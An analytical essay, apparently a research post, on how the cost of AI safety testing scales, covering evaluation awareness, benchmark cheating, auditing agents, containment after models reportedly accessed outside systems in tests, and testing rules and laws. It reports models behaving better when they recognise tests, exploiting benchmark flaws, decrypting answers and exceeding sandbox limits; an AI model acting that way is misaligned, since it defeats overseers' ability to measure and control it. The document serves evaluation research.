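Researchers can also check a model's internal activity, which may show that it recognises a test even when its written reasoning doesn't. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* examined six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and found that all of them internally distinguished tests from real use.

Anthropic identified features, or patterns of internal activity, in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had become more prominent during alignment training, some of which were associated with fake or suspicious content. According to the FAR.AI talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, when researchers suppressed these features, the model said less often that it was being tested and misbehaved more. The model therefore seems to have behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them. Another explanation is that the suppressed features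 also did something else, such as making the model cautious about suspicious requests in real use.

Singh and Chaudhary combined this kind of suppression with prompts cleaned of signs that they were tests. On 200 prompts that models strongly recognised as tests, the combination changed the models' behaviour 71% of the time on average, more than either method alone. It did not do so in the other 29% of cases, so models may still recognise many tests even when both methods are used.

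Testers can apply these methods to existing tests without rebuilding them. But they need access to the model's internals, which outside testers rarely have. They also have to know that a probe measures what they think it does. AISI's blue team did not know this, and ignored a correct warning about Cedar. To check a probe for test recognition, researchers would need examples of how the model behaves when it is sure that nobody is testing it, and a test cannot supply them.

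### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The formula with 1/(1 − q) assumes the worst case, in which a misaligned model behaves perfectly in every test it recognises. Existing models still misbehave in some of the tests they recognise. As o3 learned to mention tests more often, its rate of misbehaviour in tests did not change significantly overall.

Recognising a test can even make a model look less safe than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but models did much better when told the test's correct purpose and much worse when told a wrong one. The gap between test and real behaviour was largest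 in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

Ability tests can also overstate what a model can do. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers, so its score overstated its research skill. When a test is used to show that a model lacks an ability, overstating the ability is a safer error than understating it.

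In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude models on a task that offered an easy way to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate of cheating from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, one of the newest models, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 also hardly cheated on most of the other traps the author built, yet it did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws. The author did this work in a few days and calls it very tentative.

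These figures suggest a milder version of the formula. Let r be the share of a model's misbehaviour that remains when it recognises a test. Then

tests needed ≈ 1,000 / (1 − q + qr)

If r is 53/57, as for Fable 5.1, testers would need about 1,080 clean tests even for a model that recognised every test. If r is 7/34, as for Fable 5.2, they would need about 4,900. That is a moderate increase, far below the millions that the worst case implies.

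Relying on the milder figure for later models would be unwise, because r fell from 0.93 to 0.21 between two successive releases and could fall much further. As r approaches zero, the result approaches the worst case. Fable 5.2 may also have recognised some of the tasks before anyone added the line. In that case, its 34% was already below the rate expected in real use, and the true r is smaller than 0.21. Developers can check by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release, and Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to track this difference.

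## Ways to get the same evidence for less

The cost estimates so far are mostly for testing with the same methods at the same prices, but both can improve. A method that makes every test ten times cheaper lowers the total cost but doesn't change the growth exponent. To lower the exponent, the factor by which tests get cheaper has to keep growing as models become more capable.

### Cheaper computing

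The price of a fixed level of AI ability falls fast, but estimates of the rate vary widely. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50-fold. Ruiloba Portilla's own median, for the cost of running one group of benchmarks, is 73-fold. Giving more weight to the more precise estimates raised it to 32,000-fold, and leaving out one group of results, distorted by an early and expensive reasoning model, lowered it to 27-fold.

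If the price of a fixed ability falls 50-fold in a year, a $10 test run will cost 20 cents a year later, but only for testers who can switch to the cheapest model with that ability. The price falls largely because small new models catch up with large old ones. A developer testing its newest model will save far less, because it needs to know what that large model can do and can't test a small one instead.

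Testers pay the new model's price for every token it uses. If tokens per attempt grow 5 to 10 times a year, as estimated earlier for tasks near the limit of a model's ability, and the best model's price per token stays about the same, the cost of an attempt also grows 5 to 10 times a year. Newer models waste less. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 reached similar performance with 26% fewer computing steps on average, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. But offsetting even a fivefold annual rise would require an 80% cut every year.

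Testers do get the full price drop on the software around a test, such as simulated users, automated attackers and simple graders. This software needs only a fixed level of ability, so testers can always use the cheapest model that is good enough. At the median rate of decline, grading that costs $50,000 this year would cost $1,000 next year. Real attackers benefit too, because they can use any model with the ability they want.

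### Choosing informative tasks

Many attempts in a typical evaluation reveal almost nothing, because the tasks are far too easy or far too hard for the model. Item response theory, which comes from the design of exams for people, gives a way to find the useful ones. Its standard formula for the chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the task's difficulty and c is how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. METR's time-horizon formula is a special case, in which θ is the logarithm of the model's horizon, d is the logarithm of the human time and c is β. Nguyen and Fithian used item response theory in their reanalysis of METR's data, and their horizons predicted results left out of the fit better than METR's did.

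The information one attempt gives about θ is c² × p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. A task that the model solves half the time therefore gives about as much information as 25 equally sharp tasks that it solves 99% of the time. In adaptive testing, a program estimates θ after each answer and picks the next task from those the model has about an even chance of solving.

Cheap multiple-choice tests can be made much shorter. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) showed that 100 well-chosen questions are enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with about 14,000 questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) chose questions adaptively and got more valid and less noisy results on MMLU with a fiftieth of the questions.

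Testers can save less on agent tests, because the informative tasks are also the expensive ones. Suppose a suite has 170 tasks that the best model solves 99% of the time, at $1 per attempt, and 58 that it solves half the time, at $20 per attempt. Dropping the easy tasks would remove three quarters of the attempts and only about a tenth of the information, but it would cut the cost by just 13%. The testers would still have to write the 58 hard tasks and measure how long people take to do them.

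Adaptive testing also relies on task difficulties estimated from earlier models. A new model with an unusual mix of skills may easily solve a task rated hard, and the difficulty of a task that every earlier model failed is unknown. The method doesn't help with rare failures either, because it makes the estimate of average ability more precise. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses still takes millions of trials or some other way to measure rare failures.

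METR's quick evaluations already concentrate on the hardest tasks. In June 2026, METR gave Claude Mythos 5 only 38 of them. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on a single task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, plus a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic. It concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on work that can be checked automatically and, with less certainty, that it probably could not fully automate AI research. One demanding task can support the first conclusion because a jump in performance is easy to see. The second depends on what the model can't do on other tasks, and a strong result on one task provides little evidence of that.

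### Forecasting expensive results from cheap ones

Testers can also run a model with small token budgets and extrapolate its success rate to a large one. In a hypothetical example, a model succeeds in 5% of 100 attempts with a limit of 1 million tokens and 20% of 100 attempts with a limit of 8 million. Its success rate rises by an average of 5 percentage points each time the limit doubles. If this pattern holds for four more doublings, the model will succeed 40% of the time at 128 million tokens.

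The two low-budget sets use at most 900 million tokens, about a fourteenth of what 100 attempts at the full budget could use. But chance variation in their results makes the forecast uncertain by about 19 points either way, compared with about 10 for the direct test. The 19 points don't account for the possibility that the curve bends.

Developers have also used small models to forecast how large ones will perform. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a close prediction of GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. On a reasoning test in the same report, results had worsened as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecast from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

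Another approach is to give a smaller model more tokens to work with. On one set of science questions, Ruiloba Portilla found that models needed about 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with ten times as much computing reached with 111,000. Giving today's model 14 times as many tokens might therefore preview a larger successor. The number of extra tokens a smaller model needs to match a larger one varies between subjects, though. Of two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, the larger gained about five times as much as the smaller from each extra token on a test of scientific programming, but less than the smaller on a test of customer service.

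Forecasts of the time horizon have been too low. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. The trend since 2019 implied less than 20 hours. By November, the best models could do tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. A tester who had budgeted for human baselines using Cotra's central forecast would have had about 60% of the money needed.

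Forecasts based on benchmarks have overestimated how fast performance improves in real work. Naam found that time horizons measured on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Testers can't correct for this with a fixed conversion factor because the gap keeps changing.

For a claim that a model cannot do something, the dangerous mistake is to forecast its capability too low. Forecasts are good enough for choosing tests and deciding when to start building them, but they are weak evidence for the claim unless testers make at least some runs at the full budget.

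### AI systems as testers

A model can do much of the work of probing another model. With Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, a person describes a situation in a few sentences. One model then simulates the users and tools in a conversation with the model under test, and another reads the transcripts and scores them for behaviour such as deception. In a pilot, Anthropic applied 111 descriptions to 14 models. That gives more than 1,500 combinations from descriptions that would take a person a few days at most to write.

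Agents can also investigate without a script, though less reliably. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had agents investigate a model that Anthropic had trained to pursue a hidden goal. A single agent identified the goal 13% of the time, and a version that combined the findings of many parallel investigations identified it 42% of the time. The extra computing replaced some expert hours, but an investigation that misses the goal more than half the time can't support a claim that a model has no hidden goal.

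Marking the results is a larger expense for open-ended tasks, and AI graders make mistakes. A common remedy is to have people mark a small random sample too, and use the differences between their marks and the AI's to correct the AI's average. If AI marks are almost free, the number of human marks needed for the same precision falls by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the AI's marks and the correct ones. A correlation of 0.9 cuts the human marks about fivefold, but a correlation of 0.5 cuts them only by a quarter.

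Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction method can reduce the human labels needed by more than half. For example, suppose the model and the judge each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and never get the same one wrong. The judge marks an answer wrong whenever it disagrees, which happens on 20% of the questions, and half of those verdicts are mistaken. Here ρ² is 4/9, so 1,000 human labels shrink to about 560. If the two shared some of their errors, the saving would be smaller. A judge that was right 99% of the time would reduce the number to about 100.

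In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found savings even smaller than the theoretical maximum. The result matters most for the world's strongest model, because no stronger model can judge it. There, AI grading can at best halve the amount of human grading needed, and it doesn't change the growth exponent. Developers can save more when a large model grades a small one, or when the judge has an advantage that the tested model lacked, such as an answer key or the chance to run the code.

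AI graders save more when people only have to confirm failures. If a grader flags 100 transcripts out of 100,000, people can read those in a few days, but they still don't know how many failures the grader missed. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 of the unflagged transcripts contains a failure, they would have to read 30,000 of them and find none, by the rule of three.

Designing the tests is harder to hand over to AI models. Models designed evaluations for Kinniment and colleagues, but none was good enough for METR to use. According to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below the bar". Both findings can be true if the bar was lower than what METR needs in practice. Models may soon write usable evaluations, but METR has few tasks of this kind, so the pace of progress is hard to predict.

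Even a useful draft can make the people who work from it less thorough. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) analyses this risk for robots and other physical systems, where engineers have begun to use language models to list hazards. An engineer who starts from the AI's list tends to think in its categories, check its entries instead of looking for missing ones, and doubt any hazard it left out. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also cut the time allowed for the analysis. In Siddique's model, these effects multiply one another.

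Suppose an expert working alone finds 60% of the hazards and an AI finds 40%. If they work separately and their errors are unrelated, together they find 76%. If the expert starts from the AI's list, and each of the first three effects reduces the expert's ability to 80% of what it was, the expert finds only 31% and the pair finds 58%, slightly less than the expert alone. The 80% is invented, and Siddique's theory has not been tested directly. But the theory matters for threat modelling, where the worst mistake is to overlook a route to harm. Working separately is safer and produces a better list, but it saves no expert time because the expert still does the whole analysis.

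### Reusing earlier evidence

A tester can skip a test if an earlier result already answers the question. If a strong model lacks an ability, a weaker one probably lacks it too, and Anthropic relied on this reasoning for Haiku 5.5. But if last year's weaker model lacked an ability, that is little evidence that this year's stronger model lacks it.

Developers also stretch results over time. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the levels of ability that it considers critical. If a model stays under an alert threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay under the critical level, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* explains. If capability grows at a steady rate, the assumption holds for

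time valid = doubling time × log₂(critical level / alert level)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an alert threshold at half the critical level leaves 3.6 months before capability reaches the critical level. Leaving a year requires a threshold at about a tenth of the critical level, so more models would cross it and need full testing.

The six reviewers, all from outside DeepMind, recommend that a safety case state and justify how long it stays valid. They also want the case to specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid, because developers are actively building some of the abilities that DeepMind's case says Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks. That would be more useful than a date alone, since one unexpectedly large advance can use up a safety margin meant to last a year.

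They also could not tell whether "the model" meant only the language model or also its tools, long-term memory and safeguards, or which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use it. If a case doesn't specify what "the model" includes, nobody can say whether giving it a new tool calls for new tests.

The review itself took each of the six about a day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total. If it had begun the day the tests ended, and the test results stayed current for 3.6 months, the conclusions would have been out of date less than three weeks after the review ended. Faster progress makes careful outside review harder to fit in, even if it takes the same number of hours.

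Developers could save some of those hours by reusing arguments as well as results. The reviewers' method allows for a library of standard arguments that a developer adapts to each system. But any flaws in a reused argument carry over to the new system. DeepMind assumes in its safety case that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a highly skilled person to cause severe harm. The reviewers challenge this assumption with two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. These accidents show that a change made through ordinary channels can do great damage without stealth before anyone stops it.

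Sharing between organisations is simpler in principle. Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that using existing open tasks and tools lets builders focus on subject expertise and validation. For dangerous abilities, sharing works better for tools than for tasks, because published tasks can end up in training data. METR keeps some of its tasks private for evaluations and requires anyone who runs an open model for it to retain no data.

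Outside testers often have to reuse a result from an unfinished model. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September and concern a snapshot that a later METR report calls "Model 3 Early". Anthropic released the model on 9 November, so the conclusions apply to the released version only if the model gained little ability in those seven weeks. METR refers readers to its later assessment of AI research at Anthropic, for which it had far more internal information.

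### Expert time

How much any of these methods saves overall depends on how much of the bill it touches. If a method divides a share f of the cost by s, the fraction left to pay is

1 − f + f/s

If computing makes up half the cost of an evaluation, making it 50 times cheaper still leaves 51% of the cost, and making it 1,000 times cheaper leaves just over 50%. Faster computing would also save little time, because METR's runs could in theory finish in a day. Even instant computing would cut at most about a day from an evaluation that lasts one to two weeks. METR has also not published time horizons for some well-known models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, because its capacity is limited.

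AI already does some of the skilled work in evaluation. When ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's horizons, AI wrote practically all of the code. A person can check the results of that kind of work. But there is often no answer to check against when deciding which harms to test for, whether a stand-in task resembles the real danger, or whether a strange transcript shows a fault in the model or in the test. Experts also still have to supply human completion times for long tasks, unless testers accept estimates.

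Toby Ord, a philosopher who has studied what AI agents cost to run, expects the computing that testers can usefully devote to safety tests to grow faster each year than their staff sustainably can. This is a general judgement rather than a measured trend. Ord found METR's data too limited and noisy to support many conclusions, and notes that rising computing costs may affect METR's attempt to follow ever-longer tasks more than they affect tests aimed at safety.

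If Ord is right, computing will take up more of the money, and savings on computing will matter more. Suppose computing and staff cost the same today, and computing then grows fivefold a year while staff grows by half. Computing's share of the bill would rise from 50% to 77% after one year and 92% after two. After two years, each staff member would also be responsible for about 11 times as much computing as today, so either the automated checks would have to become much more reliable or people would look closely at a much smaller part of the results.

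## How much testing is done in practice, and what rules require

Developers rarely publish how much time or money an evaluation took, so outsiders can't easily tell whether testing has kept up with the models' capabilities. METR describes its own procedure in unusual detail.

### One evaluation, step by step

An evaluation at METR usually takes at least one to two weeks, with six runs per task and about 1,000 runs in total. Before trying out the model on practice tasks, the staff have to get access to it. They set up access controls and work out how the developer's new interface behaves if the model is unreleased, or look for a company that can run it reliably if it is open.

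After the runs, language models and keyword searches flag suspected cheating, and staff look for other cases by hand. Several people review the flagged runs and correct the scores where necessary. Staff also check that the model had enough tokens. A tester who has a model for only a few days has to skip some of this work.

Review becomes harder as runs get longer. A person would need about 50 hours to read a run of a million tokens, and about 25 working years to read 1,000 such runs. Reviewers therefore depend on software to choose what they read.

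About 1,000 runs are enough to estimate a time horizon if the tasks are hard enough. The same number gives little evidence about rare failures, because even if no run failed, we could conclude only that the failure rate was below about 0.3%.

### Outside testers' time and access

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers had days to study a model before its release, where they once had weeks. Computing costs were rising because larger tests use more tokens. Several testers often had to share one access point, and they quickly reached its usage limit.

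A token limit shared among testers can matter as much as a deadline. Suppose a tester needs 1,000 runs of 10 million tokens each, and the developer allows a million tokens a minute. The runs take about a week if the tester has the whole allowance, but about four weeks if four testers split it equally. If tokens per attempt grow 5 to 10 times a year, the allowance has to grow as fast to keep the test from taking longer.

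Lawrence Chan, by then a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing windows are short, access is limited and benchmarks are expensive because companies give access voluntarily. Testers, he said, "have to stay on their good side". That gives testers a reason not to insist on another week of testing, even when the results are unclear.

Outside evaluators were short of time before the July reports. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that they had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. With three weeks or less, they argue, evaluators can usually find obvious vulnerabilities but lack time to design new methods, build custom software around the model or repeat failed tests. Evaluators who are short of time therefore cut elicitation first, which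 makes a low score especially hard to interpret.

Testers need deeper access to models as well as more time. Most can send prompts and read answers but can't see the model's internal workings. Charnock and colleagues point out that seeing the probability of each output token gives more precise estimates than repeated sampling, and that testers who are allowed to fine-tune a model can bring out hidden abilities. Deeper access could therefore replace some trials, but it would also create more security work for the developer and increase the risk of leaks.

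A few testers have begun to get closer access to the models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. They work in a secure environment at OpenAI, under protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This should ease those four organisations' access problems, but it is a pilot at one developer, which still decides whom to admit.

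Testers also criticize the usual practice of testing just before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued in comments quoted by Axios that this is too late, because a capable misaligned model could already cause harm during training or internal tests. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) compares the problem to making computer chips, where measuring wafers after each step, rather than only at the end, shows where something went wrong while the factory can still act. Taylor helped establish the US government's AI testing body in 2023 and says its team lacked the funding and access to work inside the companies. Testing at more stages would require more rounds, so the total cost would rise even if each round cost the same.

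### Records of effort over time

METR reports that it made about 1,360 runs per model for its original time horizons in March 2025 and now makes about 1,000. The best horizons rose from about one hour to about 12 between early 2025 and February 2026. If runs had grown in proportion, METR would now make more than 16,000 per model. On this rough measure, the growth exponent of testing effort was about zero or slightly negative.

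That understates the growth in METR's work, because individual runs became longer and more expensive, and METR built harder tasks. The number of models measured is also a weak measure of effort per model. METR's log shows about one and a half new models a month between March and December 2025, and roughly the same rate up to early May 2026. The log is a poor record of METR's workload because METR prioritizes evaluations that inform decisions about autonomous AI, and publishes some results long after it starts the work.

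*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) notes that METR tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024 with far fewer resources than its own example protocol treated as conservative. METR expected its results to understate the model's ability, partly because it had little time to improve the agent software.

The length of a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model, is an unreliable measure of how much testing was done, because a developer can add pages by printing more transcripts or covering new subjects without testing any claim more thoroughly. Staff numbers and testing budgets would be better measures if developers reported them in the same way for each model, separated testing from other safety work, and stated how much computing power the testers used.

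### Containment as a new cost

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during testing, as Taylor recounts. Testers now have to spend more on containing models, and that spending provides no additional evidence about what the models can do.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began to review past runs. By 31 August it had resumed them under new rules, set out in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Tests of hacking ability should run without internet access by default, and testers should verify the isolation before every evaluation. Before the test, they should also have the model itself look for weaknesses in the test environment, under close supervision, and confirm that each task is solvable. During the test, a monitor should follow the model's reasoning,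 actions and network traffic, and stop any run that goes out of bounds.

The costs of safety work grow in different ways. Testers can use one secure environment for many models, but they have to search it for weaknesses again with each stronger model, which may find some that its predecessor missed. Monitoring uses computing on every run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that safety monitoring adds about 20% to OpenAI's computing during development. If that percentage stays the same, monitoring will need ten times as much computing whenever development does.

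Monitoring also has to be fast. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new tools should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity and automatically pause the work if nobody resolves the alert in that time. A company that runs tests day and night therefore needs people on call at all hours.

Reviewing past runs is another large job. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. If such runs were evenly spread, an evaluation of 1,000 runs would have a 4% chance of including one. A later review covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One person reading a transcript a minute would need about 4,000 working years, so software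 has to do nearly all of this work.

Security also takes skilled people away from other projects. Starting in April, before the incidents came to light, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). If the engineers stayed for two months on average, they did 25 person-years of work. By comparison, the outside review of DeepMind's safety case took one person about four months. Most of the engineers' work protected the whole company, so only part of it counts as testing effort.

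Delay may be the largest burden. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had already slowed its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI then paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Pausing training along with evaluation helps testers because the model does not become more capable while they cannot test it.

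### What isolation costs in realism

In October, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that the company will restore access only when it is confident it can control its agents. The cutoff removes a danger to other people's systems, but customers will use the same models with internet access.

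Testers can give an offline model saved web pages and simulated services, which may be enough to measure whether it can find a fact or use a program. This setup is less suitable for learning how the model reacts to a website that changes, a stranger who replies or an unexpected chance to get around a restriction. Simulations that include these take more work to build, and any flaw in them may reveal to the model that it is being tested.

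If isolation raised the share of tests that a model recognises from 50% to 90%, the worst-case formula for test recognition would require 10,000 clean tests instead of 2,000. Nobody has published a measurement of this effect.

Clear boundaries in the prompt have a similar drawback. Anthropic wants every prompt in a hacking test to state which targets and actions are in scope. This makes the test safer and should have little effect on how well it measures ability, but it makes the results less useful for predicting how the model would behave without such instructions. Hsu and Arnesen found that models behaved much better when researchers told them the correct purpose of a test.

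Testers could keep a few live tests for questions that a simulation can't answer. For unreleased models, Anthropic now decides case by case with its outside evaluators whether to run live tests, depending on whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted scope. A more capable model makes a live test more informative but also harder to monitor.

### Company rules for retesting

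The first company frameworks tied testing to growth in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. OpenAI's 2023 beta version of its Preparedness Framework called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from the same year, set the threshold at a fourfold increase and also required tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Under its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

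These rules set how often developers test. If effective compute grows by a factor G in a year and the rule requires a test after every m-fold increase, then

rounds of testing per year = log G / log m

With tenfold annual growth, OpenAI's rule would require about 3.3 rounds of testing a year, Anthropic's 1.7 and DeepMind's 1.3. Hundredfold growth would only double those numbers. The rules don't specify whether each round needs more tasks, tokens or experts than the last.

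When progress speeds up, a fixed testing interval allows more capability growth between tests. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six. At the doubling time of 207 days that Kwa and colleagues measured, the time horizon would grow about 1.8 times in six months. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, it would grow about 3.2 times. To keep growth between tests at 1.8 times, Anthropic would have to shorten the interval to just over three months.

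Later frameworks give more weight to abilities and releases. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework applies to new or updated deployments that might plausibly reach one of its capability thresholds. Under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic writes risk reports that an internal stress-testing team and some outside reviewers examine. Abilities and releases are a better basis than compute for deciding what to test, since a new tool can make a model more dangerous without further training. But a developer can calculate in advance when a compute-based rule will apply, and has more discretion in judging whether a model might plausibly reach a capability threshold.

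In September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation, or a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November it had introduced safety cases, along with its reviews before internal use and release. Safety cases could make testing effort grow with capability, because the same claim about a stronger model requires better evidence. But OpenAI has not tied a safety case to any amount of testing, so whether effort grows depends on how strict the reviewers are.

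In December, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before they continue (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The company would use several measures, including how well a model predicts text, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. The proposal leaves open where the first threshold should be and how a developer would pass the check.

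### What laws and codes require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the clearest number. As Charnock and colleagues explain, it treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week for the two Claude models. METR's procedure would fit easily within four weeks, but a single run of an agent that works on one project for a month would take the whole period.

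The 20-day target does not change with the model's capability. The Code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so a developer could give testers the full 20 days but too few tokens to use the time well. A longer testing period can also make the results less accurate, because the developer may change the model substantially between the start of testing and release.

American state laws mostly regulate what AI developers document and disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers, a trade publication. The frameworks let outsiders see what a company has promised, but each company decides how much testing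 its framework includes.

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If time horizons are still doubling every 3.6 months by then, they will grow about tenfold between audits. An audit can show whether a company followed its procedures, but auditors would have to check separately whether those procedures were still adequate for the latest model.

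At the federal level, Executive Order 14409 uses a classified test of hacking ability to determine which models it covers, according to Taylor. Coverage therefore depends on capability, which is closer to testing in proportion to risk. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body that would test models up to thirty days before release. Taylor objects that companies would control the measurement of their own products, and wants a public set of government tests alongside the classified ones.

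### How thin testing delays detection

Bova and colleagues offer a simple model of what happens when testing falls behind. They place dangers on a single scale from mild to severe and let r(y) be test sensitivity, the rate at which tests at level y detect an AI system that has reached that level. They also assume that no test gives a false alarm. Testers estimate the system's danger level as the highest level that any test detects, so their estimate can be too low but never too high.

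Suppose the danger threshold is y\* and the AI system has really reached the higher level y. The chance that testers have missed the crossing is

chance of a miss = e^(−R)

where R is the total sensitivity of the tests between y\* and y, or the area under the curve r between those levels. If the sensitivity is a constant k, then R = k(y − y\*), and testers detect the crossing after about 1/k levels on average, provided the scale extends far enough.

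In their worked case, danger is measured from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and systems become one level more dangerous per time step. They compare strong testing with testing a quarter as sensitive, then let both fall to a very low sensitivity above level 6, perhaps because nobody has paid for new tests. Their results correspond to sensitivities per level of 2 for the strong testing, 0.5 for the weaker testing, and 0.1 for both above level 6.

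| Testing | Chance of missing the crossing by level 10 | Average delay when testers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | below 0.01% | 0.5 steps |
| Weak throughout | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| Strong up to level 6, then very weak | 9% | just under 0.5 steps |
| Weak up to level 6, then very weak | 41% | 1.3 steps |

The delay in the last row is shorter than in the second only because it leaves out the many crossings that testers never detect. If one level meant a doubling of the time horizon, a delay of 1.5 steps would last more than five months at the current pace, and a delay of half a step would last less than two months.

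Bova and colleagues also simulate a market in which developers fund many new tests at first and then cut back under pressure to release products. The early tests keep the estimate accurate for a while. Then AI systems outgrow them, and the estimate falls far behind shortly after the danger threshold. The good early record could mislead people into thinking they understood the danger. Starting late also makes testing harder, because testers have to build more tests in less time and know less about where to aim them.

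The simulation assumes that a given amount of work gives about the same sensitivity at every level. That is optimistic if each level is a doubling of the time horizon, because human baselines then cost twice as much with each level. As an extension of the simulation, suppose the budget stays fixed and sensitivity halves with each level, starting from 0.5 just above the threshold. The sensitivities (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on) never add up to more than 1, so the chance of missing the crossing never falls below e^(−1), or 37%, however dangerous the systems become. To keep sensitivity at 0.5, spending would have to double with every level, a growth exponent of 1.

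The numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows how to measure the sensitivity of a real evaluation. Dangers do not fall on one scale, and tests can give false alarms. Bova and colleagues say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and the worked case leaves out systems that deliberately underperform on tests. The model is more useful for deciding how to allocate a testing budget. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers. A developer may be surprised by a jump in capability if it tests only near the frontier, and may not notice systems approaching a distant threshold if it tests only for that threshold.

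### A fixed minimum or testing in proportion to risk

The argument for a fixed minimum testing time starts with competition. A company that spends an extra month on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, so both have a reason to cut back. A minimum that applies to everyone removes the advantage of cutting back, and a regulator doesn't need to understand the model to check how many days it was tested. A developer who tests in proportion to risk also has to know the risk before testing, and a fixed minimum avoids this circular problem.

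A uniform minimum requires the same effort for a small update as for a large advance. Charnock and colleagues instead suggest three levels of access for evaluators. Ordinary prompting and basic information might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. A significant jump in capability would call for more information and limited access to the model's internals. A step change, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation, could justify full access.

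A hypothetical company releases ten models a year, two of them at the frontier, and has 200 days of outside testing to divide among them. Under a uniform rule, each model gets 20 days. If the eight lesser models get 5 days each instead, each frontier model can get 80 days, four times as many, without increasing the total.

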